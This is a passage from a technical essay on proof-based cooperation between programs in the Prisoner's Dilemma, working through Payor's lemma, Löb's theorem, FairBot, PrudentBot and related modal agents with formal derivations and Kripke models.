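Payor had tried both formulas in March 2023 in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, a follow-up to Critch's post. The follow-up presents five constructions, three of them for two agents. In those three, only A makes a self-referential check, and B cooperates if A provably does. B's condition is a one-way implication, so B could be FairBot or a program that also cooperates in other cases.

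**Checking that A→B.** The simplest construction is

A ↔ □(A→B)

□A → B.

A searches for a proof that B cooperates if A does, and B searches for a proof that A cooperates. The derivation is short:

1. ⊢ A → □A, because A is equivalent to a boxed sentence.
2. ⊢ A → B, from line 1 and B's condition.
3. ⊢ □(A→B), by necessitation.
4. ⊢ A, by A's definition.
5. ⊢ B, because necessitation turns line 4 into ⊢□A.

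Line 1 uses internal necessitation, and the construction fails without it. The comparison with days, in which "provably" means "yesterday", shows this. On that reading, B does today what A did yesterday, and A cooperates today unless yesterday A cooperated and B defected. The two can then alternate forever, with A cooperating only on odd days and B only on even ones. A defects on even days because the day before, it cooperated and B did not. It cooperates on odd days because it defected the day before.

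Payor uses a similar picture in his 2026 comments and calls it "discursive time", a term he credits to Sam Eisenstat. In his version, internal necessitation means that once a sentence stops being provable, it stays unprovable on all later days. A's cooperation is equivalent to a provability claim, so A cannot cooperate again after defecting, which makes the alternation impossible.

The flaw Payor identifies is in the two-way arrow. Line 1 holds only if A cooperates solely for the stated reason. If A might also cooperate for reasons nobody can prove anything about, we know only □(A→B)→A. A might then cooperate for one of those reasons, B would not notice, and A→B would be false.

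In PA, Löb's theorem repairs this, though the purpose of the construction was to avoid using that theorem. By monotonicity and internal necessitation, the one-way condition gives ⊢□(A→B)→□A, and B's condition extends this to ⊢□(A→B)→B, so ⊢□(A→B)→(A→B). This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem for the sentence A→B, so PA proves A→B, and the rest of the derivation works.

Without it, cooperation can fail, as a model with two worlds shows. Each world has arrows to itself and to the other, A holds at only one of them, and B holds at neither. Neither □A nor □(A→B) holds anywhere, so both one-way conditions are satisfied. Necessitation, distributivity and internal necessitation also hold in this model. At the world where A holds, A cooperates but not legibly, since □A is false there, and B does not cooperate in return.

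Payor concludes that A→B is the wrong counterfactual. If A is cooperating for a legible reason, it should not matter that A could have cooperated for an illegible one.

**Checking that □A→B.** A small change removes the problem:

□(□A→B) → A

□A → B.

A now needs to prove exactly B's condition. PA proves □A→B by assumption, so necessitation gives ⊢□(□A→B), and therefore ⊢A. Necessitation again gives ⊢□A, and therefore ⊢B.

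This derivation needs only necessitation. The match between two Payor-style agents also required monotonicity, because B's response to □A had to be derived there, whereas here it is given. A's condition can be one-way, so A can also cooperate for other reasons, legible or not. When A acts on its condition, its cooperation becomes provable, which makes the hypothesis □A true and so secures B's cooperation.

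Payor calls this the cleanest two-agent construction he knows and says it works for mostly the right reasons. His reservation is that A's condition is about A, when it should be about the condition itself. The agent needs to check whether *acting on this condition* would be enough for cooperation. If A has several independent rules that can each lead it to cooperate, "A provably cooperates" could be true because of any of them.

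**Giving the mechanism its own name.** The third construction separates the part that breaks the loop from the rest of the agent:

□X → A

□A → B

X ↔ □(X→B), or alternatively X ↔ □(□X→B).

A now cooperates if X provably fires, and X fires if there is a proof that this would bring about B. Both versions of X rely on the same chain of implications. Internal necessitation gives □X→□□X, applying monotonicity to A's condition gives □□X→□A, and B's condition gives □A→B. Together, these give ⊢□X→B.

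If X ↔ □(□X→B), applying necessitation to ⊢□X→B gives ⊢X directly. If X ↔ □(X→B), we first combine ⊢□X→B with X→□X to get ⊢X→B, and necessitation then gives ⊢X. In either case ⊢□X follows, which gives A, then □A, then B.

Factoring out X means both versions need internal necessitation. B responds to a proof about A, and A responds to a proof about X, so two boxes separate B from X. Internal necessitation supplies the second box. When A checked □A→B directly, there was only one box, so this step was unnecessary.

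In return, the construction answers both earlier complaints. Only X needs an exact two-way definition, so A may have any number of other reasons to cooperate. The condition on X also concerns only X, not the agent as a whole. Payor says that A only has to reveal a mechanism that can compel it to cooperate, and B only has to check that mechanism. Similarly, a customer can rely on a shop's binding refund policy after reading it, even if the owner's general conduct is hard to predict.

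In all three constructions, A breaks the loop and B waits for it to do so. If both agents only waited, they would be two FairBots, and proving that they cooperate would require Löb's theorem. A larger group also requires deciding who chooses, and the last two constructions settle this in opposite ways.

### Three agents that each check for themselves

Here every agent chooses. Each one cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would bring along the other two:

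□(□A→B∧C) → A

□(□B→A∧C) → B

□(□C→A∧B) → C

Payor proves that all three cooperate by removing one agent at a time. If we assume that C provably cooperates, then A and B only have each other to worry about, and the argument for two agents applies. In full:

1. ⊢ □A∧□C → B. If A and C are both provable, then □B→A∧C is provable too, since its second half is. B's condition then makes B cooperate. The same holds for the other agents, so any one of them cooperates if the other two provably do.
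2. ⊢ □C → (□A→B), which rearranges line 1.
3. ⊢ □□C → □(□A→B), by monotonicity and distributivity.
4. ⊢ □C → □(□A→B), by internal necessitation.
5. ⊢ □C → □(□A→B∧C), because □C lets us add C inside the box.
6. ⊢ □C → A, by A's condition. Exchanging A and B gives ⊢□C→B.
7. ⊢ □C → A∧B, from line 6.
8. ⊢ C, by necessitation from line 7 and C's condition.
9. ⊢ A∧B, from line 7, since line 8 gives ⊢□C.

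Line 4 uses internal necessitation. A's reasoning about B relies on the assumption □C, so □C has to hold inside A's box as well as outside it. Two Payor-style agents don't need this principle because there is no third agent whose cooperation we have to keep assuming. For larger groups, the proof repeats the same cycle. If any one agent cooperates when all the others provably do, then any two cooperate when the rest provably do, and so on until no agent's cooperation has to be assumed.

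Reading "provable" as "true yesterday" shows what goes wrong without internal necessitation. Each agent then cooperates today unless it cooperated two days ago and one of the others defected yesterday. Suppose A defects on Monday, B on Tuesday, C on Wednesday, A again on Thursday, and so on in rotation, with the other two cooperating each day. On Thursday, A defects because it cooperated on Tuesday and C defected on Wednesday. B cooperates because it defected on Tuesday, and C cooperates because neither A nor B defected on Wednesday. The pattern repeats forever, with every agent following its rule. Such a cycle is possible with three Payor-style agents but not with two.

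Kripke models with transitive arrows exclude the rotation and show how the argument grows. Take the two-way versions of the rules and suppose that A defects at the starting world. Then there is an arrow to a world w₁ where A provably cooperates but B or C defects. Suppose B defects there; the case where C defects is the same with B and C exchanged. Then there is an arrow from w₁ to a world w₂ where B provably cooperates but A or C defects. A's cooperation was provable at w₁, so A cooperates at w₂ and C defects. Then there is an arrow from w₂ to a world w₃ where C provably cooperates but A or B defects. B's cooperation was provable at w₂, so B cooperates at w₃. A's was provable at w₁, which also has an arrow to w₃ because the arrows are transitive, so A cooperates at w₃ too, which is a contradiction.

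With two agents, the contradiction comes at the second world, and with three it comes at the third. Each further agent adds one more world because every step uses up one possible defector. The worlds can also be described as players imagining one another: A imagines B, who imagines C, and with ten agents the chain is ten deep. Critch's theorem avoids this nesting. Payor finds it neat that individual checking works but concedes that it is not easy to see why.

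### One process for the whole group

The last construction moves the choice out of the agents altogether:

□X → A

□X → B

□X → C

X ↔ □(□X→A∧B∧C).

Three members of a group agree on a trusted process or leader, X, and each cooperates if X provably activates. X activates exactly when there is a proof that everyone will cooperate if X provably activates. Let A, B and C stand for the three members cooperating. The members' conditions together imply □X→A∧B∧C, so PA proves it. Necessitation gives ⊢□(□X→A∧B∧C), which makes X activate. Applying necessitation again gives ⊢□X, so everyone cooperates.

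Like the two-agent construction in which A checks □A→B, this construction needs only necessitation. The proof is just as short for a thousand members as for three, because no member has to reason about any other. It is this simple because X's condition uses □X. If X were defined by □(X→A∧B∧C) instead, the proof would need X→□X, and therefore internal necessitation, since the members respond to a proof that X activates.

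Payor calls this the cleanest approach he knows for groups. But he does not clearly prefer it to individual checking, because a central process is open to manipulation and other problems when the verification is unreliable.

A's rule mentions X but not B or C, so all of A's protection comes from the condition on X. Suppose that A cooperates only when X provably activates, and that proofs are sound. Then A is safe, because X activates only if there is a proof that everyone cooperates when X provably activates. But if somebody tampers with X so that it activates without that proof, A and B will cooperate even if C intends to defect, and nothing in their own rules will stop them. Having each agent check for itself requires a longer proof, but it gives some protection against a single point of failure, because a faulty check in one agent leaves the others with their own checks.

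Payor's suggestions for real groups combine the two approaches. A group could entrust the choice to one or a few leaders who are transparent to its members and whom the members have reason to trust. Members would also build trust with each other so that they can draw on one another's judgement. If you think your friend Bob mostly checks things properly, you can treat his opinion of the group as evidence and need not repeat all his work. A member who finds that the leaders are not transparent to everyone, or that others are unable to do the checking, should make this widely known. A group that cannot establish that it is trustworthy may have to dissolve and reorganize into structures that can. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* adds that "yes requires the possibility of no". If a leader approves every plan, the approval carries no information about whether the group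 will follow through.

Payor's advice is informal, and the theorems do not establish it. They assume perfect proofs about fully known programs, while the advice is about what to do when knowledge is incomplete. By the end of the post, Payor was no longer sure that the constructions avoid Löb's theorem.

In his review comment on Critch's post, Payor does say that the ideas help him tell high-integrity situations from low-integrity ones. He does not define the terms there, but the constructions suggest a reading. They rely on cooperation that others can verify, so good intentions that nobody can check don't help the proof. A high-integrity group would then be one whose members can find out whether it will do what it has agreed to do, and a low-integrity group would make this hard to find out. On his website, where his main concern is AI development, Payor objects to giving more power to systems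 whose structure hides whether they have integrity. As a practical test, he suggests picturing how a situation would look if the people involved were trying to create integrity and how it would look if they were trying to undermine it, then comparing both with what is happening.

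## Whether these agents differ from FairBot

FairBot cooperates when □B holds, and a Payor-style agent cooperates when □(□A→B) holds. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (March 2026) treated these as two different agents. A follow-up published on 18 July, *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, concluded that they are the same. This is correct for agents that search for proofs in PA, and it is the main objection to the idea that Payor found a new way for programs to cooperate.

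### Why the two rules coincide in PA

The Payor-style rule, A ↔ □(□A→B), is an equation with A on both sides. If we treat B as given and solve for A, the claim is that □B is the only solution.

One way to guess the solution is to replace the A inside the box with a sentence that is certainly true. The assumption □A then holds automatically and drops out, which leaves □B. To check the guess, put □B in place of A on the right-hand side. This gives □(□□B→B), which should be equivalent to □B. One direction is easy:

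1. ⊢ B → (□□B→B), a tautology.
2. ⊢ □B → □(□□B→B), by monotonicity.

The other direction needs Löb's theorem, in its form as a single formula:

3. ⊢ □B → □□B, by internal necessitation.
4. ⊢ (□□B→B) → (□B→B), from line 3.
5. ⊢ □(□□B→B) → □(□B→B), by monotonicity.
6. ⊢ □(□B→B) → □B, which is Löb's theorem.
7. ⊢ □(□□B→B) → □B, from lines 5 and 6.

So □B is a solution, and it is the only one because GL gives a unique solution to any such equation in which A appears only inside boxes. Alberucci and Facchini (2008), in *On Modal µ-Calculus and Gödel-Löb Logic*, credit the existence of a solution to de Jongh and Sambin, who proved it independently, and its uniqueness to Bernardi, de Jongh and Sambin. The solution is unique because, if we work backwards from the ends of the paths in a Kripke model, the equation determines A at each world in turn.

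Barasz and colleagues show that uniqueness also holds in arithmetic, so PA proves A ↔ □B for any agent that follows Payor's rule. The definition of a modal agent lets its formula mention the opponent's moves but not its own. They prove, more generally, that allowing its own move as well produces no new agents, because one can always solve for that move and eliminate it. A Payor-style agent is therefore a modal agent in the 2014 sense, and solving for its move shows that it is FairBot.

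The Payor-style agent follows the same rule as FairBot but has different code. No modal opponent treats the two differently, but an opponent that compares source code might, just as it might distinguish two FairBots written in different programming languages. The Payor-style agent is also as safe as FairBot, because B is about how the opponent plays against the agent itself. JustBot, another program in the 2014 paper, lacks this safety because it cooperates when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. It makes the same move as FairBot against everyone, but an opponent that recognises FairBot's code can cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot.

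Other self-referential rules simplify in the same way. The mechanism X ↔ □(X→G) has the solution □G, so in PA the choice between Payor's two boxed formulas doesn't affect when the mechanism fires. An agent that cooperates when it can prove that both players make the same move, A ↔ □(A↔B), is also FairBot.

The lemma itself is open to the same objection. Line 6 and its easy converse make □(□x→x) equivalent to □x. Substituting □x into the premise of Payor's lemma, □(□x→x)→x, turns it into □x→x, the premise of Löb's theorem. Someone who has established one premise in PA has therefore established the other. Demski, in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, writes both results as two-way statements:

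□(□x→x) ↔ □x (Löb)

□(□(□x→x)→x) ↔ □x (Payor)

In Demski's terms, Löb's theorem makes trust in x equivalent to belief in x, and Payor's lemma makes believing that trust in x would bring x about equivalent to belief in x. In both, belief in x trivially implies the other condition, and the theorem is the converse. Demski observes that people usually take Löb's theorem as bad news, since it means one can trust only what one already believes.

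### Löb's theorem from Payor's mechanism

In 2023, soon after writing up his constructions, Payor noticed that their central mechanism could prove Löb's theorem. He had hoped the constructions would apply where the theorem doesn't, and he said he no longer had a working explanation of why they should.

The proof takes any sentence P and a mechanism X that aims at it:

X ↔ □(□X→P).

The diagonal lemma supplies such an X for every P. Suppose, as in Löb's theorem, that ⊢□P→P. Then:

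1. ⊢ X → □X, because X is equivalent to a boxed sentence.
2. ⊢ X → □□X, from line 1 and internal necessitation.
3. ⊢ X → (□□X→□P), by distributivity from the definition of X.
4. ⊢ X → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ X → P, from line 4 and the hypothesis.
6. ⊢ □X → □P, by monotonicity from line 5.
7. ⊢ □X → P, from line 6 and the hypothesis.
8. ⊢ X, because necessitation turns line 7 into X's condition for firing.
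9. ⊢ P, from lines 5 and 8.

This closely resembles the usual proof of Löb's theorem, with X in the role of the auxiliary sentence Ψ. For Payor's other mechanism, X ↔ □(X→P), the correspondence is exact. Let Ψ be the sentence X→P. Then X is equivalent to □Ψ by definition, so Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ→P, which is the equation defining Löb's auxiliary sentence. The mechanism therefore fires exactly when Löb's auxiliary sentence is provable. In the version with □X, the corresponding sentence satisfies the same equation with one extra box, Ψ ↔ (□□Ψ→P).

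Payor's agents contain Löb's auxiliary sentence, or a close relative of it, which is why the remaining proof is so short.

Payor objected that FairBot's rule is a poor model of choosing. Two rules can give the same move against every modal opponent and still describe different ways of arriving at it, much as two sorting programs can return the same list after different steps. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* values the new definition because a player could actually go through the reasoning it describes. The paper still uses Löb's theorem to show that the old and new definitions agree.

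In a comment under the March post, its author describes using GL once, to translate FairBot's condition into Payor's, after which K4 is enough to work out how matches end. The author admits to generalising from a few examples. With this method, no later step has to rely on the argument that "this would lead to an infinite discussion, so it doesn't happen". For agents in PA, this helps whoever is following the proof but doesn't change the agents' moves.

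### When avoiding Löb's theorem changes the outcome

One can reply to the objection that the equivalence itself depends on Löb's theorem. Demski makes this point about the two decision procedures that the theorem and the lemma suggest. They look closely related when □ means provability, but that relation won't hold where Löb's theorem fails.

However, only the step from FairBot's rule to Payor's needs Löb's theorem. For the other direction, the first four lines of the proof above, with A for X and B for P, give ⊢A→□B without using Löb's theorem or the hypothesis. Monotonicity gives the converse, since B implies □A→B. So K4 is enough to show that every agent following Payor's rule also follows FairBot's.

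That step fails in the model with one world and an arrow from the world to itself, which obeys all the principles of K4. If x is false there, x ↔ □x holds but the premise of Payor's lemma does not, so FairBot's rule allows mutual defection and Payor's excludes it. K4 therefore can't establish that FairBot cooperates with itself, though it can establish this for a Payor-style agent. (Demski's one-formula version of the lemma needs internal necessitation, unlike the lemma itself, to carry the premise one box deeper.)

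The comparison with days shows the same failure without the strange arrow. A comment under *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* points out that "provably" could mean "on every earlier day" instead of "yesterday", which would make the relation between days transitive. FairBot then becomes an unforgiving player that defects forever once its opponent has defected. If there was no first day, two such players may always have been defecting.

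In K4, two Payor-style agents cooperate with each other, while two FairBots may not. However, the Payor-style rule, A ↔ □(□A→B), can be inconsistent when the opponent is DefectBot. In the one-world model, a box makes no difference to a sentence, so the rule becomes A ↔ (A→B). Since B is false for DefectBot, A would have to be true exactly when it is false, which is a contradiction. Therefore, no agent that follows the rule against every opponent can exist in this model.

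The same difficulty arises under any notion of proof that obeys K4, if a Payor-style agent can play every opponent. In the framework of Barasz and colleagues, an agent is a formula of arithmetic, so for any sentence P there is an opponent that ignores what it reads and cooperates if and only if P is true. A Payor-style agent that can play all of these opponents provides a mechanism X ↔ □(□X→P) for every P. The nine-line proof then shows that Löb's theorem holds, so the agent is FairBot again.

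For an agent of this kind, avoiding Löb's theorem can change the outcome only if internal necessitation or distributivity fails. Both hold in PA and the usual stronger systems, so for agents that search for proofs in one of those systems, only the proof changes. The outcome does differ when provability is replaced by belief above a fixed probability.

The agents differ if "provably" is read as "yesterday", because internal necessitation fails under that reading. FairBot becomes tit-for-tat, and Payor-style agents do better than it when each kind plays against its own. Against DefectBot, though, tit-for-tat always defects, while the Payor-style agent defects today only if it cooperated two days ago. It therefore alternates between two days of cooperation and two of defection, and DefectBot exploits it half the time. FairBot's protection against defectors depends on A implying □B, and the proof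 of that implication used internal necessitation. In a weaker logic, the Payor-style rule thus makes mutual cooperation easier to secure than FairBot's rule does, but it may lose this protection.

The equivalence also requires both boxes in the agent's rule to stand for the same formal system. Critch's theorem about groups allows them to differ. If everyone searches for proofs in PA, the condition □_A(□_E E→E) reduces to □E, and each agent cooperates if PA proves that everyone does. Suppose instead that A searches in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, and that the only other member searches in PA but defects whatever it finds. A sentence is provable in both systems exactly when PA proves it, so □_E is provability in PA.

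PA proves that the other member defects, so it also proves that E is false. If PA proved E as well, it would be inconsistent, but PA+1 has the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PA+1 therefore proves that □_E E is false, which makes □_E E→E trivially true because its first half is false. A finds this proof, and its condition requires it to cooperate with a defector. An agent that searched PA+1 for a proof of E itself would find none and defect.

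This doesn't contradict Critch's theorem, which assumes that every member keeps to its condition. But *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* describes the group's cooperation as unexploitable, which isn't true for a member whose system is stronger than the part the group shares. Löb's theorem holds for both systems in the example, so its availability doesn't explain why Payor's condition changes what an agent does here.

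### How many FairBots there are

Payor's condition is equivalent to FairBot's, and *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) adds another equivalent definition, which Slepnev gave in an old forum post. Equivalent here means that, whichever sentences stand for the two players' moves, PA proves one definition exactly when it proves the other. Because the same agent has turned up several times, the 2026 post considers whether there are any others of its kind.

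The move of a rank-0 modal agent depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent plays against it, not on how the opponent plays against a third program. Its rule has the form A ↔ φ(B), where every B in φ is inside a box. The post conjectures that if a rank-0 agent is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, then GL proves φ(B) equivalent to □B.

A comment under the post settles the matter by modal depth, which is the largest number of boxes nested inside one another. At depth 1, a rule can depend only on whether □B, □¬B and □⊥ hold. There are four possible situations:

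- PA is inconsistent and proves everything.
- PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates.
- PA is consistent and proves that the opponent defects.
- PA proves neither.

A rule specifies whether to cooperate in each of the four situations, so there are sixteen rules. An unexploitable agent can't cooperate when PA proves that the opponent defects. It can't cooperate in the last situation either, because the opponent might be a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. This program defects, but PA can't prove that it does.

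Four rules remain: never cooperate (⊥), cooperate only if PA is inconsistent (□⊥), cooperate only if PA is consistent and proves B (□B∧¬□⊥), and cooperate whenever PA proves B (□B). The first two agents defect against themselves. So does the third, since it would have to find a PA proof of its own cooperation, which would also prove that PA is consistent. That leaves the fourth, FairBot, so the conjecture is true at depth 1.

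At depth 2 it is false. The counterexample is the agent that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation:

A ↔ □□B.

Against its own copy, the rule becomes x ↔ □□x. Internal necessitation gives □x→□□x, so ⊢□x→x, and by Löb's theorem the agent cooperates. The agent also can't be exploited, because if it cooperates, PA proves □B. Everything PA proves is true, so PA proves B, and therefore B is true.

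GL does not prove □□B equivalent to □B. A model with two worlds shows this, where a single arrow runs from the first world to the second and B is false at the second. No arrow leaves the second world, so □B holds there, and □□B holds at the first. But □B fails at the first world because B is false at the second.

If PA is sound, □□B and □B have the same truth value, so the agent and FairBot make the same move whenever their opponents treat them alike. They differ in what PA can prove about those moves, and other agents respond to that difference. PrudentBot, for example, cooperates with FairBot and defects against this agent. The comment lists further counterexamples, including rules with three or more boxes in front of B and the version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. So there are infinitely many such agents, and two FairBots that use different formal systems can count as different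 agents.

Another comment suggests that the problem with the □□B agent might be that PA+1 can't prove the agent defects against DefectBot, and so can't prove the agent is unexploitable. Requiring *provable* unexploitability would not save the conjecture, though, because FairBot isn't provably unexploitable either. PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to rule out FairBot being exploited by the program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent.

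A weaker requirement is that PA+1 prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. This would exclude the □□B agent and keep FairBot, but it would also admit an agent that cooperates when □B holds, or when □□B holds and PA doesn't prove that its opponent defects. That agent is unexploitable, cooperates with itself, and is distinguishable from FairBot in GL.

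## How the agents treat defectors and unconditional cooperators

CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, so no loop arises when an agent plays them. These matches are the easiest to work out, and they show where the agents' safety comes from.

### Opponents with a fixed move

When the opponent is CooperateBot, PA proves B, so it also proves □A→B. Necessitation gives ⊢□(□A→B), and therefore ⊢A. The Payor-style agent cooperates, although this has no effect on what CooperateBot does. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* accepts this result as playing fair rather than playing to win.

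However, the opponent has to cooperate *provably*. An opponent that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent does cooperate, but PA cannot prove this. The Payor-style agent follows the same rule as FairBot, so it defects and scores 3.

Against DefectBot, B is false and □A→B amounts to ¬□A, so the rule becomes

A ↔ □¬□A.

The agent cooperates with a known defector exactly when it can prove that its own cooperation is unprovable. In the language of *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, DefectBot can betray only a player whose cooperation is provable, and the agent defects because it cannot rule that out. The equation has a simple solution:

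1. ⊢ A → □□A, by internal necessitation, because A is equivalent to a boxed sentence.
2. ⊢ A → □¬□A, by the rule.
3. ⊢ A → □⊥, because a proof of □A and a proof of ¬□A together make a contradiction.
4. ⊢ □⊥ → A, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including ¬□A.

So A ↔ □⊥, and the agent cooperates with DefectBot only if PA is inconsistent. For FairBot, the same result follows in one step because its condition □B is already □⊥. *Modal combat*, Arbital's encyclopedia article on these tournaments, shows this derivation.

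PA is consistent, so the agent defects. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA cannot prove this, but PA+1 can. The writer of the Kripke-frames post, transhumanist_atom_understander, had not tried this match before publishing and was surprised to need a consistency assumption. The assumption is necessary because the agent cooperates if a certain proof exists and defects if none exists, and an inconsistent system would prove everything.

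The same holds for every agent that cooperates exactly when it finds certain proofs. PA can prove that such an agent cooperates whenever it does, but can never prove that it defects, because a proof that the search fails would also prove that PA is consistent.

### A group with a known defector

Critch's theorem does not cover a group in which one member breaks its condition. Suppose that everyone searches in PA for a proof of □E→E, where E again says that everyone cooperates. A cooperates exactly when it finds the proof, and another member always defects. Then:

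1. ⊢ ¬E, because PA proves that the other member defects.
2. ⊢ □E ↔ □⊥, by monotonicity, because E and ⊥ are provably equivalent.
3. ⊢ (□E→E) ↔ ¬□⊥, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ A ↔ □¬□⊥, by monotonicity from line 3 and A's rule.

If the group contains a known defector, □E→E is equivalent to the consistency of PA. A therefore cooperates exactly when PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot do this if it is consistent, so A defects. Adding more members doesn't change the result, because one defector is enough to refute E.

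These four lines use only necessitation and monotonicity, the two rules behind Payor's lemma. So wherever the lemma lets a willing group cooperate, A's response to a known defector depends on whether the system proves its own consistency. Cooperation does not need Löb's theorem here, but protection from exploitation needs at least a special case of it, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a system kept both rules and proved its own consistency, A would cooperate with a player it could prove to be a defector. The same thing goes wrong for the agent that searches in PA+1 while the rest of its group uses PA.

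A small change to what counts as a proof causes the problem in arithmetic itself. Under a definition based on a 1936 idea of the logician J. Barkley Rosser, a sentence counts as proved only if its proof appears in a fixed list of all proofs before any proof of its negation. If PA is consistent, this doesn't change which sentences count as proved. But PA can now show that E is not one of them, by exhibiting a proof of ¬E and checking the finitely many earlier entries. This refutes □E and so proves □E→E. A finds that proof and cooperates with the defector. A designer might well add such a check as a precaution against contradictions. Rosser's notion need not obey monotonicity, so the check could also prevent A from cooperating with some willing groups. A similar danger arises when □ stands for belief above a fixed probability.

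The two-player rule A ↔ □(□A→B) avoids exploitation differently. The solution A ↔ □⊥, derived from internal necessitation and distributivity without Löb's theorem, makes the agent defect as long as PA is consistent. A comment under *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* likewise notes that a proof of non-exploitability refers to internal necessitation.

If a system with all three principles proved its own consistency, this rule would produce a contradiction instead of cooperation with DefectBot. The system would prove ¬A from A→□⊥, then ¬□A, then □¬□A, which is equivalent to A and so contradicts ¬A. The diagonal lemma guarantees that PA contains such a sentence A, so the match against DefectBot also gives a short proof of Gödel's second theorem.

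### Why anyone would defect against CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues count cooperating with an unconditional cooperator as a fault, since the agent gives up a point and gets nothing for it. They think the word "agent" misleads people into seeing it as a virtue. Their example is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, though it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and nobody feels obliged to cooperate with it by spreading it. They add that the case would change if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, since one might then negotiate with it.

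There is also a reason to defect against CooperateBot that doesn't depend on the example. Suppose computation slightly reduces an agent's payoff. CooperateBot gets FairBot to cooperate with the least computation, so in a population of FairBots, an agent does better by dropping the proof search and always cooperating. But the best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, so the population becomes easy to exploit as more agents make this change. An agent that defects against CooperateBot removes the incentive to make it.

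### PrudentBot

PrudentBot is the 2014 answer. Let P say that PrudentBot cooperates, Q that its opponent cooperates with it, and R that the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot. Then

P ↔ □Q ∧ □(¬□⊥→¬R).

PrudentBot cooperates when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it (□Q) and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot (¬R). PA+1 proves ¬R exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥→¬R. The requirement □Q makes PrudentBot as safe as FairBot.

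CooperateBot fails PrudentBot's test because it also cooperates with DefectBot. With Q and R both true, the rule reduces to P ↔ □□⊥, so PrudentBot cooperates exactly when PA+1 is inconsistent. Since PA+1 is consistent, PrudentBot defects and scores 3. PA+2, which adds the consistency of PA+1, proves that PrudentBot defects.

FairBot passes PrudentBot's test, which requires a proof of ¬□⊥→¬R, where R means that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥ holds, so the formula is a tautology. PrudentBot's rule then reduces to P ↔ □Q, where P means that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and Q means that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot's rule is Q ↔ □P, so both cooperate by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥ holds, so it passes its own test and cooperates with its copies.

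If the search for ¬R used PA instead, it would need a PA proof of ¬□⊥ to succeed. No such proof exists, so this variant would defect against FairBot and against itself. The search needs a stronger system because PA never proves that a proof-based agent defects, even against DefectBot.

The test needs at least PA+1, and some reasonable agents pass only at higher levels. The agent that cooperates on □□B fails at PA+1 because it cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □□⊥ holds, and PA+1 cannot refute □□⊥ without proving its own consistency. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 fails for the same reason, although it differs from the ordinary FairBot only in trusting PA. Barasz and colleagues recommend using a much higher PA+n for the test, which admits more partners without making the agent less safe. But no n admits every reasonable partner. They describe a family of slow FairBots that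 cooperate only if PA+K is consistent and proves the opponent's cooperation, and they sketch a proof that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the members whose K is large enough.

This sensitivity bothers Demski. In *Comparing Payor & Löb* he observes that the choice between PA and PA+1 should hardly matter to someone confident that both are sound, yet it can determine whether cooperation based on Löb's theorem succeeds.

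Arbital goes too far in writing that PrudentBot dominates FairBot. Against a program that cooperates with any agent that provably cooperates with CooperateBot, FairBot scores 2 and PrudentBot scores 1, because only FairBot meets that condition. The 2014 paper proposes that such programs would not arise naturally, and that PrudentBot is good enough for the opponents one should expect. This seems right for some of the odder programs in the paper, but less obviously so for one that punishes the exploitation of cooperators, since people often punish such exploitation.

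### Can an agent be prudent without a third program?

Several people thought the test against DefectBot was a hack. Joseph, a commenter on the Kripke-frames post, argued that what matters is whether the opponent will defect against *you* if you defect. Payor agreed, and also found it arbitrary to assume exactly one extra level of soundness.

Barasz and colleagues had already proved that if an agent's rule mentions no third program, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Suppose PA proves X, the sentence that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves □X, and therefore that FairBot cooperates. PA proves the same of CooperateBot, so a rule that depends only on the opponent's move in this match must treat the two alike. Mutual cooperation with FairBot always requires a proof of X, because FairBot cooperates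 only if it finds one. An agent of this kind therefore cannot reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot.

In 2026, transhumanist_atom_understander nevertheless proposed a Payor-style PrudentBot without a third program:

P ↔ □(□P→Q) ∧ □(□¬P→¬Q).

The agent considers two cases, one in which there is a proof that it cooperates and one in which there is a proof that it defects. It cooperates if its opponent provably matches its move in both. Its author said that this "sounds prudent". Against CooperateBot, the second condition requires a proof of ¬□¬P, which would amount to a consistency proof, so the agent defects, as it should.

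The proposal runs into trouble with FairBot, which passes only if it defects in the imagined world where PrudentBot provably defects. Proving that it does requires assuming that PA is consistent, as in the match against DefectBot. There it was enough to assume consistency at the starting world, but here the agent needs consistency in the world it imagines, and the assumption does not extend to that world. The author called this "fatal" for the proposal and said it gave some intuition for why the original PrudentBot uses PA+1.

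The proposed PrudentBot in fact defects against every opponent, including its own copy. An inconsistent system proves both P and ¬P, so □⊥ implies □P and □¬P. If both of the agent's implications hold, then □⊥ implies both Q and ¬Q, so □⊥ is false. Proving both implications would therefore require PA to prove its own consistency, so the rule reduces to P ↔ □⊥ whatever Q is.

If the rule is repaired by limiting the second condition to consistent cases, as □(¬□⊥∧□¬P→¬Q), that condition always holds. The rule still consists of boxed sentences, so □⊥ implies P, and a proof of ¬P would yield a proof that PA is consistent. PA can therefore refute ¬□⊥∧□¬P, the antecedent of the second condition. The rule then reduces to □(□P→Q), the Payor-style FairBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot again. The 2014 theorem rules out every other repair that doesn't involve third programs.

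### SharkBot

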